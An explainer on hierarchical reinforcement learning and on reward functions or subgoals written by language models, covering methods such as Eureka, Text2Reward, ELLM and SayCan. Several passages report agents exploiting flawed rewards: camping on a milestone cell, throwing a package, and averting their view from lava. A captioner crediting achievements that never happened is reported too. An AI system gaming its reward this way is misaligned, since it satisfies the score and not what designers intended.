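# Using language models to generate reward functions for hierarchical reinforcement learning

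## Rewards, goals and two-level policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does or reaches in its environment, and training raises the expected sum of these numbers. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into two policies, which are rules for choosing what to do next. The high-level policy picks an intermediate aim, called a subgoal, every few steps, and the low-level policy chooses the individual actions meant to reach it. This division suits long tasks that fall into stages. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot to push a block out of its way and then walk to a target.

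The high-level and low-level policies both need a reward. For a long task, it is easy to define completion but hard to write a rule that scores progress towards it. Researchers have begun using language models to write that rule or to propose the subgoals. How much such a rule can help depends on how each level learns from its own experience.

### Learning from one reward

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, a list of five things:

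$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s, a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward worth less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

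Take a corridor of thirteen cells, numbered 0 to 12. The agent starts in cell 0 and has 12 steps. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. Reaching cell 12, the final goal, pays 1, and everything else pays 0. (Strictly, the number of steps left is part of the state too, since cell 11 is worth something with one step to go and nothing with none.)

What the agent tries to make large is the discounted return, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward:

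$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A perfect run down the corridor receives its reward of 1 on the twelfth action, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return from the start is $0.9^{11}$, about 0.31. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of the discount with an even shorter corridor, which has three cells, an exit at each end and a reward at only one exit. At $\gamma = 0$, only the move that reaches the reward has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, both directions have the same value in the middle cell, because an agent that goes the wrong way can turn round and still reach the reward. At a value such as 0.9, the shorter route has the higher return.

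Many learning methods estimate a Q-function, which is the return to expect after taking a particular action in a particular state and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

An agent with a good Q-function needs no further plan; it takes the action with the highest value.

Every step of practice yields one transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A replay buffer keeps them,

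$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}$$

and the learner trains on the same transitions many times over, which matters when each one costs a robot's time. Most of what is in the buffer comes from older versions of the policy. Learning from such experience is off-policy learning, and its best-known form is the Q-learning update, given here as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) have it in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods:

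$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The formula does not include the policy that gathered the transition. The update takes only $r$ and $s'$ from the past, so an old transition stays usable as long as the same action in the same state would still produce the same distribution of rewards and next states. This condition holds in the corridor, where a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 throughout training.

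The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero and no attempt has yet reached cell 12. Every stored reward and every estimate of future reward is then 0, so each update adds $\alpha[0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0] = 0$. Even after a thousand failed attempts, the Q-function still gives right and left the same value. An agent that picks its moves at random succeeds only if it goes right twelve times in a row, which happens on average once in $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ attempts.

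Neural networks do not solve this problem, even though they carry values over from familiar states to similar ones. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent that rarely meets the reward has no large region of high values to generalise from. Even after the first success, high values spread slowly. If the learner replays the successful attempt in its original order, the first pass raises only the value of stepping right from cell 11, the next pass reaches cell 10, and so on back to the start.

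### Goals as inputs, and a second level

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, so that one policy can pursue many goals. Its Q-function and reward also depend on the goal, since reaching cell 4 is a success only if the agent was sent there. Because the goals share one Q-function, practice at getting from cell 3 to cell 4 can improve the estimate for getting from cell 7 to cell 8. The goal is often a state or part of one, but Klissarov and colleagues also count instructions in ordinary language as goals.

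In a two-level agent, one such policy gets its goals from another. *LGR2* (Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri, 2024) trains robots with a high-level reward from a language model. In its notation, the high-level policy $\pi_H$ chooses a subgoal $g_t$ every $k$ steps, and the low-level policy $\pi_L(a \mid s, g_t)$ acts on it for those $k$ steps. The final goal, $g^{\star}$, is what the user asked for and does not change during the attempt. If $k$ is 4 in the corridor, the high level makes three choices per attempt, while a single-level agent makes twelve.

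A two-level policy can make random exploration more likely to succeed. Suppose the low level is perfect, always stepping toward its subgoal, and the high level picks subgoals at random from the thirteen cells. The attempt succeeds if the first subgoal is 4 or beyond, the second 8 or beyond and the third 12, which has probability $\frac{9}{13} \times \frac{5}{13} \times \frac{1}{13}$, about one in 49. The low level's own problem is also small. Moving at random, it covers four cells in four steps once in 81 tries. But the one-in-49 figure assumes that the low level has finished learning, and in practice the two levels usually learn together.

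An older design, the options framework, also puts long courses of action under a high-level choice. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and a set of states in which the option may start. In their example of opening a door, the policy controls reaching for, grasping and turning the knob; the option stops when the door is open, and it can start only where there is a door. The high level chooses among such options. Sutton and colleagues showed that any fixed set of options turns the original task into a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions last for varying lengths of time, and that standard planning and learning methods carry over to it.

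In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the high level can choose any subgoal in the goal space instead of picking from a menu of skills. It may choose a subgoal that the low level has never reached or never could reach, and a single low-level policy has to handle them all. The distinction between options and subgoals is not sharp. Klissarov and colleagues treat each subgoal as the label of an option, and an option can have a time limit just as a subgoal has its $k$ steps. It matters more here whether the skills are fixed, as they are in the result of Sutton and colleagues. Fixed skills give the high level a stable problem, but a menu drawn up in advance may leave out the best behaviour altogether. Skills that are still being learned do not provide that stability, whether they are called options or subgoals.

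### Which level gets which reward

The high level normally receives the task's own reward, added up over the $k$ steps during which its subgoal was in force:

$$r^H_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1}$$

(Some authors discount inside the sum.) The low level receives a separate reward for approaching or reaching the subgoal, whether or not the subgoal was a good one. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this "pseudo-reward" to distinguish goal-conditioned hierarchies from the options framework.

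The low-level reward can take different forms. Nachum and colleagues use the negative of the distance to the subgoal, so every step closer immediately raises the reward. Levy and colleagues use −1 until the agent reaches the subgoal and 0 when it does, which is again sparse, but over far fewer steps. Researchers have not settled whether the low level should also receive the task's reward. Klissarov and colleagues list systems that withhold it, systems that combine it with the subgoal reward and systems that have no subgoal reward, and note that nobody has yet compared these choices thoroughly.

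In the usual arrangement, the low level gets dense feedback and many tries. The high level, as *S3* (Jerath, 2026) observes, gets sparse, late feedback that also depends on how well the low level performs. In one failed attempt in the corridor, the high level set sound subgoals of 4, 8 and 12, but the agent got to cells 3, 5 and 7.

| Steps | Cell at the start | Subgoal | Cell four steps later | High-level reward |
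|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 9–12 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

Each row is one high-level transition, stored as $(s_t, g^{\star}, g_t, r^H_t, s_{t+k})$; the first row is (0, 12, 4, 0, 3). The high-level reward is 0 in all three rows, even though only the first subgoal was reachable. A better low-level policy would have reached subgoal 4, but subgoal 8 was five cells from cell 3 and subgoal 12 was seven cells from cell 5, so no policy could have reached either in four steps. With a distance reward, the low-level policy at least learns from the first attempt that cell 3 is closer to subgoal 4 than cell 0 is, whereas with the −1 and 0 reward it receives −1 at all twelve steps.

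### Why old high-level experience goes stale

Off-policy learning needs the same choice in the same state to keep its consequences. For the low level's actions it does. For the high level's subgoals it does not, because the consequence of a subgoal is whatever the low level makes of it. This is the non-stationarity of hierarchical learning. Write $\pi_L^{(m)}$ for the low-level policy after $m$ rounds of training. Then, in the formula of Singh and colleagues, the state $k$ steps after a subgoal $g_t$ has the distribution

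$$p^{(m)}_{g_t}(s_{t+k} \mid s_t) = \Pr\left(s_{t+k} \mid s_t,\ g_t,\ \pi_L^{(m)}\right)$$

and this changes with $m$ although $s_t$ and $g_t$ stay the same. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write the distribution out in full, and their version shows where the change comes from. Slightly simplified, it is

$$p^{(m)}_{g_t}(s_{t+k} \mid s_t) = \sum \prod_{i=t}^{t+k-1} \pi_L^{(m)}(a_i \mid s_i, g_t)\; p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

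where the sum runs over all the actions and intermediate states that could fill the $k$ steps. Only the factor $\pi_L^{(m)}$ carries an $m$. The environment's own law $p$ is the same throughout, a fact on which Liu and Jing (2026) build in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*: a learner that looks at individual actions instead of whole subgoals has stable data again.

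In the corridor, suppose that early in training the low level steps toward its subgoal with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays put, and that later the probability is 0.95. From cell 0 with subgoal 4, the early low level is in cell 4 after four steps 32% of the time, and most often it is in cell 3. The later one is in cell 4 81% of the time. The total variation distance between these two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, is about 0.50. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines non-stationarity as this distance between one training iteration and the next, and bounds it by how much the low-level policy changed in between. Small updates therefore mean small drift per iteration, but a replay buffer holds transitions from many iterations, so the small drifts can add up.

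Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, state that for a fixed state and subgoal, the distributions of the next high-level state and the reward both change during training. They can change separately. At cell 0 with subgoal 4, only the transitions change. The reward is 0 however well the low level walks, because the final goal is too far away. At cell 8 with subgoal 12 and four steps left, the expected reward also changes, from 0.32 to 0.81. A buffer filled half from each period would put the value of that choice at 0.57, which is wrong for both the earlier and the later low level.

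The reward can also drift while the destination stays the same. Liu and Jing give the example of two low-level policies that reach the same place, one collecting a total reward of 1 on the way and the other 10. This cannot happen in the corridor, where the only reward is at the end, but it easily could in a task that penalizes energy use or collisions.

Gürtler and colleagues point out another problem when a subgoal ends as soon as the agent reaches it. As the low level gets faster, the time between high-level decisions shrinks. If the environment has moving parts, such as a ball in flight, an agent that reaches its subgoal sooner finds itself in a different situation. A fixed interval of $k$ steps between high-level decisions avoids this problem.

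One option is to discard old experience and learn only from what the current policies do. For a version of this, Manenti and Iannelli proved that two-level Q-learning converges when the two levels update on different timescales, given finitely many states, actions and goals, and bounded rewards. Their proof requires each level to gather its data with a policy derived from its current Q-values, so it does not cover training on old transitions from a replay buffer. Nachum and colleagues chose off-policy training, which reuses old experience, because it generally needs far fewer interactions with the environment. Most methods that keep a replay buffer rewrite the stored transitions before training on them.

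Given the same three starting cells and subgoals as in the failed attempt, a perfect low level ends in cells 4, 7 and 9 instead of 3, 5 and 7, so all three stored next states are out of date. The stored rewards are still correct, because even a perfect low level earns 0 on each of those stretches. A new reward function for the high level, however well written, would leave the outdated next states in the buffer.

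## Reward functions that a language model writes or applies

A language model can supply a reward in four ways. It can fill in the numbers in a formula that people wrote beforehand, write the reward function as program code, judge whether an attempt succeeded, or choose the better of two situations so that a separate reward model can learn from its choices. The main practical difference is how often the language model has to run.

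| What the model supplies | What it sees | When it runs | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for a template | The instruction and a list of permitted reward terms | Once or twice per instruction | A person watching the robot |
| Reward code | The task description and the environment's code, or a summary of it | Once or a few times per candidate reward, outside training | A code interpreter, then the policy that the reward produces |
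| A verdict on success | The user's aim and a record of the attempt | Throughout training | Usually nothing |
| Choices between pairs | Two states, clips or stretches of behaviour | While comparisons are being collected | The policy that the fitted reward produces |

### Filling in a template

People usually give instructions as outcomes ("stand up"), while a robot needs a command for every joint. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, bridged the gap with a reward of fixed form, whose numbers GPT-4 filled in:

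$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each residual $r_i$ measures how far a quantity is from its target $\psi_i$. The norm $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much the term counts. For example, if a robot should raise its body to height $\psi$, the residual is $h - \psi$, where $h$ is its current height. People wrote the residuals, and the model chose only the weights and targets.

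The language model wrote the reward function in two calls. In the first, the "motion descriptor", it filled in a plain-English template listing what the robot's body and limbs could do. In the second, the "reward coder", it turned this description into code that sets the weights and targets. The prompt for the second call contained the permitted functions, an example of a well-formed answer and some rules. At every control step, a planner searched for a sequence of actions with a high total reward and carried out its first action. Because this is model-predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, there was no policy to train, and a user could watch the robot and type a correction at once. Teaching a four-legged robot to moonwalk, for example, took four instructions.

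Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm that has a dexterous hand. It solved 90% of them, while a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills solved 50%. Without the motion descriptor, the code for opening a drawer often rewarded an open drawer but not bringing the hand to the handle. Each type of robot needs a new template, and the template does not allow rewards to change during a task.

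### Verdicts and comparisons

When the model judges success directly, its answer is the reward. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Reward Design with Language Models*. According to *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), their language model gave a binary reward in negotiation games based on what the user wanted. The user doesn't have to define a good negotiator in code, but the model has to keep answering throughout training. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a query at every step computationally prohibitive. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for simulated tabletop tasks on 50 million steps, so a judge that scored every step would have to answer 50 million times per policy. Judging once per attempt needs far fewer queries, but the reward is again sparse.

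A judge also needs to see what success depends on. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing rewards, two researchers rated videos of trained robots. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark's own scores on tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on tasks such as scratching a patient's itch (0.36), where success depends on contact forces that are hard to see in video. The paper suggests that models that judge from video may have the same problem.

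Comparisons ask less of the judge, which only has to pick the better of two. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Training adjusts $R$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If a language model prefers cell 8 of the corridor to cell 7 in 73 of 100 answers, the fitted reward for cell 8 is 1 higher than for cell 7. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot be used to determine whether either cell is good.

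In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), a language model compared captions of pairs of situations in the game NetHack, and a reward model fitted to its choices then rewarded the agent. After the fitting, the language model no longer has to run. R\*, a method described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, needs even fewer queries because the language model writes small programs that make the comparisons. The fitting then sets the numerical parameters of a reward function written as code. Another method, for the racing game Gran Turismo, uses comparisons only to choose among finished reward functions. One model describes paired clips of drivers trained with those functions, and another picks the better driver.

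### Writing the reward as code

Reward code runs without the language model, at the speed of the simulator. If the reward changes, a learner can easily recompute the reward of every transition in its replay buffer.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes and a list of useful mathematical functions. In one variant, the prompt also included an expert's reward for the most similar known task. An interpreter ran the code and returned any error messages to GPT-4 until the code worked, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. This process catches errors such as misspelt variables, but it doesn't detect rewards for the wrong thing. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards roughly matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards in learning speed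 and success rate. On four tasks, they learned faster or succeeded more often. The comparison favoured the expert-written rewards because the learning algorithm had been tuned to them.

In the interactive version, a person watches a video of the trained policy and comments in ordinary language. When a simulated four-legged robot had learned to lie down on its back, one sentence about the correct orientation of its body was enough to fix the behavior.

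Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revisions too. They treated reward design as a search problem: find the reward $R$ whose trained policy gets the best score on the task,

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R} F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm and $F$ is the task's own measure of success. In the corridor, $F$ would be the share of attempts that end in cell 12. Eureka's search goes round in a loop:

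1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs.
3. $F$ scores the policies. Eureka keeps the reward behind the best one and lists the values that each of its components took over the course of training.
4. GPT-4 reads this reward with the list, which Ma and colleagues call "reward reflection", and writes 16 revised versions.

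The list matters because a final score does not show which part of a reward failed. If the reward for touching an object stays at zero throughout training, the policy never touched the object. When the score was the only feedback, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average. Revising rewards also helped more than generating extra first attempts, as two rounds of 16 rewards outperformed a single round of 32.

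Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Ma and colleagues trained 400 policies for each task, over five searches of five rounds each. They also needed $F$ as code, and a policy can do well on $F$ without doing what people want. For example, when GPT-4 revised the reward for a running humanoid using human comments, the humanoid ran more slowly than the one from the automatic search, but 15 of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

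### A corridor reward with a mistake in it

Asked for a denser reward for the corridor, a language model might well write this:

```python
def reward(next_cell):
    r = 0.0
    if next_cell == 12:        # final goal
        r += 1.0
    if next_cell in (4, 8):    # milestones on the way
        r += 0.5
    return r
```

The code runs and its comments describe a sensible plan, but it gives the milestone bonus at every step that ends in cell 4 or 8, not just on arrival. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. An agent that walks to cell 4 and stays there collects the bonus nine times, totaling 4.5. Discounting at 0.9 per step does not fix this, since the totals become 0.92 and 2.23. In a two-level agent, the high level would learn to choose subgoal 4 three times in a row, and a perfect low level would keep the agent there.

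Rewarding each milestone only once per attempt fixes the problem. The function then has to record which milestones it has rewarded, and this record has to be part of the state if the reward is to depend only on the current state and action. Rewarding the agent only when it enters a milestone from the left would stop it from earning more by standing still, but it could still earn more by stepping back to cell 3 and forward again. It could enter cell 4 at steps 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 and collect 2.5, which is more than the 2 for reaching the goal. Some progress rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged.

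Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto MC-Reward*, encountered the same kind of pacing in Minecraft. Their system uses a language model in three roles. A designer writes the reward code, a critic reviews it up to three times before training, and an analyser reads the last moments of failed attempts and suggests changes. The designer gets the format of the agent's observations instead of the game's source code, and its code can store information from one step to the next.

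In the search for diamonds, an early reward for moving taught the agent to walk back and forth, so the designer changed it to reward visiting new places. The agent also kept dying in lava, so the designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then learned to look up or down, which kept the lava out of view but also stopped it from exploring. It turned away from the lava and kept searching only after the designer also restricted its viewing angle. The critic had read all these rewards before training, but the mistakes became clear only from the agent's behaviour. On the longer task of obtaining a diamond from scratch, the final agent succeeded in 36.5% of attempts.

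### What works better now, and the cost in training runs

Most of the cost of a search like Eureka's comes from training a new policy for every candidate reward. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, start each new policy from the best one so far. Their method, ROSKA, mixes its network parameters with random ones,

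$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

because a fully trained network can be slow to adapt to a different reward. Short trial runs of training find a good value of $\alpha$ for each new reward. ROSKA also keeps asking for new rewards until one beats the current best.

ROSKA scored higher than Eureka on all six robot tasks, by 95% on average, with 89% as much training experience. Both methods had five rounds of six rewards, so Eureka ran at a much smaller scale than it originally did. For a humanoid robot, keeping all the old parameters gave a score of 6.2, worse than the 7.2 from starting afresh, while mixing old and new parameters in a proportion chosen by search gave 9.1. This may explain why a simpler version of the idea, starting from the best earlier policy, brought no clear benefit over nine tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward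 Design*.

Other researchers changed the search method. Gao and colleagues arrange the rewards in a tree, so that the model can return to an earlier branch instead of always revising the latest winning reward. Liu and colleagues keep a library of reward terms, credit each term according to how well it tracks performance, and restore the previous library when a round fails. With about the same number of training runs for each method, Liu and colleagues report an average 25% above the best competing method on seven tasks, mostly locomotion, and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks.

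Nearly all of the 25% lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The average measures each score in multiples of the gap between a sparse reward and an expert's reward, and for this task the gap is only 0.04 to 0.11, so small differences in score there have a large effect on the average. Without this task, Eureka has the highest average of the three methods, at 1.64 against 1.56 for the library and 1.49 for the tree. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, performance on three test tasks fell to 41% of its former level, a bigger drop than from removing any part of their method.

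Lee and colleagues changed the feedback that the language model receives about each policy. In their experiments, a humanoid trained on Eureka's reward delivered a package by throwing it, and the reward statistics did not show this. Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to score each stage of the task from video of the trained policy. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions more closely. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged how closely the policies followed the instructions, so that result depends on how well such models judge video.

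The fairest comparison so far is the one in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. It gave five of six published methods the same 40 training runs per search (the sixth, CARD, used far fewer), with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and breeds new ones from the high scorers, did best overall. None of the others was consistently ahead of the rest. Of 30 separate design choices, only four clearly helped:

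- testing the version of the policy that earned the most from its own reward, instead of the last one;
- giving the model a summary of the feedback;
- scoring candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of the exchange.

Two new recipes, each adding a few simple choices to RDA, ranked first and second among eight methods over 21 simulated robotics tasks. The second-ranked recipe never uses the benchmark's score during the search. The rankings reflect only scores, and several high-scoring policies moved in ways no one would have wanted.

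The table counts the candidate rewards per search, most of which mean a full training run. All these searches train single-level policies.

| Search | Candidate rewards | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | 16 × 5 = 80, repeated 5 times per task | GPT-4 |
| ROSKA, Huang and colleagues | 6 × 5 = 30, plus short trial runs | GPT-4o |
| Tree search, Gao and colleagues | 80, or 512 for harder tasks | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
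| RDA, Lee and colleagues | 4 × 5 = 20, or 8 × 5 = 40 | GPT-5 |
| Library of terms, Liu and colleagues | 3 × 9 = 27, repeated 3 times per task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | 8 × 5 = 40 | Claude Opus 5 |

Some methods train on far fewer rewards. CARD first checks whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, and trains only on rewards that pass. It used about a tenth of the other methods' training steps and performed worse, though by less than the reduction in training would suggest. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a Eureka-style baseline with GPT-6 Astra for only two rounds of two rewards each. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) has the model rewrite the robot's control code after each trial instead of using reward learning. This takes much less computation, but peak performance is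 somewhat lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

More rounds do not always help much. With 16 candidates in total, splitting them across several rounds instead of one made little difference on seven of ten tabletop tasks. On three of the harder tasks, a single round did worst.

### Why one reward for a whole long task is hard to write

A reward for a long task has to guide the agent at every stage of the task and of learning. Huang and colleagues stress the stages of learning. The same function must give useful feedback to a robot that cannot yet stand and to one that is refining its gait, so the space of possible rewards to search is very large.

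A reward function must also weigh the stages of the task against each other. A humanoid that has to push a heavy package must walk to it, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and Lee and colleagues point out that too much weight on any one of these disrupts the others. The weights get harder to set as the task gets longer. With a milestone bonus of $b$ instead of 0.5 in the faulty corridor reward, and no discounting, walking to the goal earns more than standing in cell 4 only if $2b + 1 > 9b$, so $b$ must be below 1/7. In a corridor ten times as long, with 120 steps and a milestone every four cells, the condition is $29b + 1 > 117b$, so $b$ must be below 1/88. Other terms, such as a penalty for energy use, can easily outweigh a bonus that small.

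Even when the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance, an agent can still earn more from intermediate progress than from success. Li and colleagues set the reward for progress at 0.1 and the reward for success at 1. Their diamond search lasts up to 60,000 steps, so an agent could in principle collect 6,000 in progress rewards, before discounting, without finding a diamond.

The search for a reward function can also suffer from sparse rewards. Gao and colleagues note that on complex tasks, the first candidates often produce policies that score close to zero. The task score then does not distinguish a nearly correct reward function from a useless one, just as the Q-function in the corridor did not distinguish right from left. Gao and colleagues instead have the language model estimate how promising each reward function is, but these estimates are untested.

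Splitting the task makes each of these problems smaller. Ma and colleagues did this to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen, choosing the stages themselves. They first had Eureka's language model write a reward for turning the pen to arbitrary positions and trained a policy on it. They then trained that policy further to pass through the positions of a spin in order. The final policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while one trained from scratch on Eureka's reward did not complete a single cycle.

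## Subgoals that a language model proposes

Ma and colleagues chose the stages themselves in the pen-spinning experiment, but a language model can also choose them. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a model breaks the task of getting through a locked door into picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. Such a list gives the stages in order but provides no rewards, so a low-level policy cannot learn from it until something scores the policy's attempts.

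As with other low-level rewards, the score can come from a test of whether the agent has reached the subgoal or from a measure of distance or similarity to it. For a subgoal in ordinary language, a program first has to connect the words to the state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) allows three kinds of test: a signal from the environment, a trained classifier, or a question to the language model. (A model can also turn a whole list of subtasks into one score of progress, which is a form of reward shaping.)

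Any system of this kind has to make three decisions:

- which subgoal comes next;
- whether the low level can reach it from the current state;
- when the subgoal counts as done.

A language model's general knowledge helps most with identifying useful subgoals. For example, it may propose fetching a key to open a door without any information about whether the robot can grip the key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may propose subgoals that are plausible but physically infeasible. In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, the model proposes several lists of subgoals, an agent trains on each, and the list with the highest average return is chosen. This requires one training run per list.

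### Rewarding whatever the model suggests

The early system ELLM makes the first decision with a language model and has no separate check for the second. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, wanted an agent to practise useful behaviour before anyone gave it a task. At each step, a program described the agent's surroundings in words. A language model read the description with a list of possible actions and suggested goals, such as chopping a tree when one was in view. A second program described what the agent then did, and the reward depended on how well this description $c$ matched the closest suggestion $g_i$:

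$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i\, \text{sim}(c, g_i) & \text{if this is above a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A smaller language model turns both texts into vectors, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them. The agent can receive a reward for each goal only once per attempt.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, 64.9% of the language model's suggested goals were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6% did not fit the situation, 16.4% defied common sense, and 5.0% were impossible under the game's rules. The game filtered out some of these mistakes, since an agent cannot earn a reward for something it cannot do. None of the rewarded goals were impossible and only 1.1% did not fit the situation, but 32.4% defied common sense.

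The agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per attempt. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with hand-coded rewards for valid goals unlocked about nine. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so ELLM gave no reward for making one. Du and colleagues point out that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill.

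They also replaced the program that described the agent's actions with a trained captioning model. The model often reported achievements that had not happened, which can lead to the agent being rewarded for them. Performance fell but was still fairly good.

ELLM has no high-level policy that picks one goal and holds it for several steps, so it is not a full hierarchy. Showing the agent the suggested goals brought no significant advantage during the practice phase.

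### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, added a check on feasibility. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one. Their system, SayCan, has the model score a fixed list of trained skills instead of writing freely. That rules out the vacuum cleaner, but a skill on the list can still be wrong for the moment. SayCan therefore picks the skill $\ell$ with the highest product of two probabilities, given the instruction $i$ and the state $s$:

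$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; p(\ell \text{ is useful} \mid i)\; p(\ell \text{ succeeds} \mid s)$$

The language model supplies the first factor and a value function supplies the second. If the reward is 1 when a skill ends in success and 0 when it ends in failure, with no discounting, the skill's expected return equals its probability of success. Suppose the model assigns 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". With no sponge in view, the probability of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. The products are then 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. After each skill, the model scores the list again, until "done" ranks highest.

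Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a real kitchen. It performed nearly twice as well with feasibility estimates as without them. The estimates came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but policies trained to imitate demonstrations had higher success rates, so an estimate could describe a different policy from the one moving the robot.

SayCan also depends on its list of ready-made skills. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A ready-made skill for opening doors may fail, and the agent has no other way through. Many newer robots have no such list. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes π0.5, a model that writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" before it produces the movements. People can easily read and correct such subgoals, but according to the survey, the robot needs feedback during execution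 to detect when the words don't match the scene.

### Learning which instruction to follow

The subgoals can also come from a document, which leaves the high-level policy to learn when each one applies. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) does this for RTFM, a grid game with monsters and items where the text explaining how to win changes from game to game. Its method, HRLLI, splits the text into sentences, and every ten steps the high-level policy selects one for the low-level policy to act on. A small language model with fixed parameters turns the sentences into vectors, and a trained layer maps these into the same space as the game states so that the high-level policy can score how well each sentence matches the state.

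HRLLI has no test of whether the agent can follow a sentence or has finished with it. The next choice comes after ten steps whatever has happened. The high level learns from

$$R_k = \sum_{t} \hat{r}_t + 0.01\,\cos(u_k, z_k)$$

where the sum runs over the ten steps. $\hat{r}_t$ is a reward predicted by a model trained on past transitions, $z_k$ is the vector of the chosen sentence and $u_k$ is the average vector of the states that followed. The cosine term gives the high level some feedback even when the game pays nothing. The low level learns from the game's own reward plus a tenth of the predicted one.

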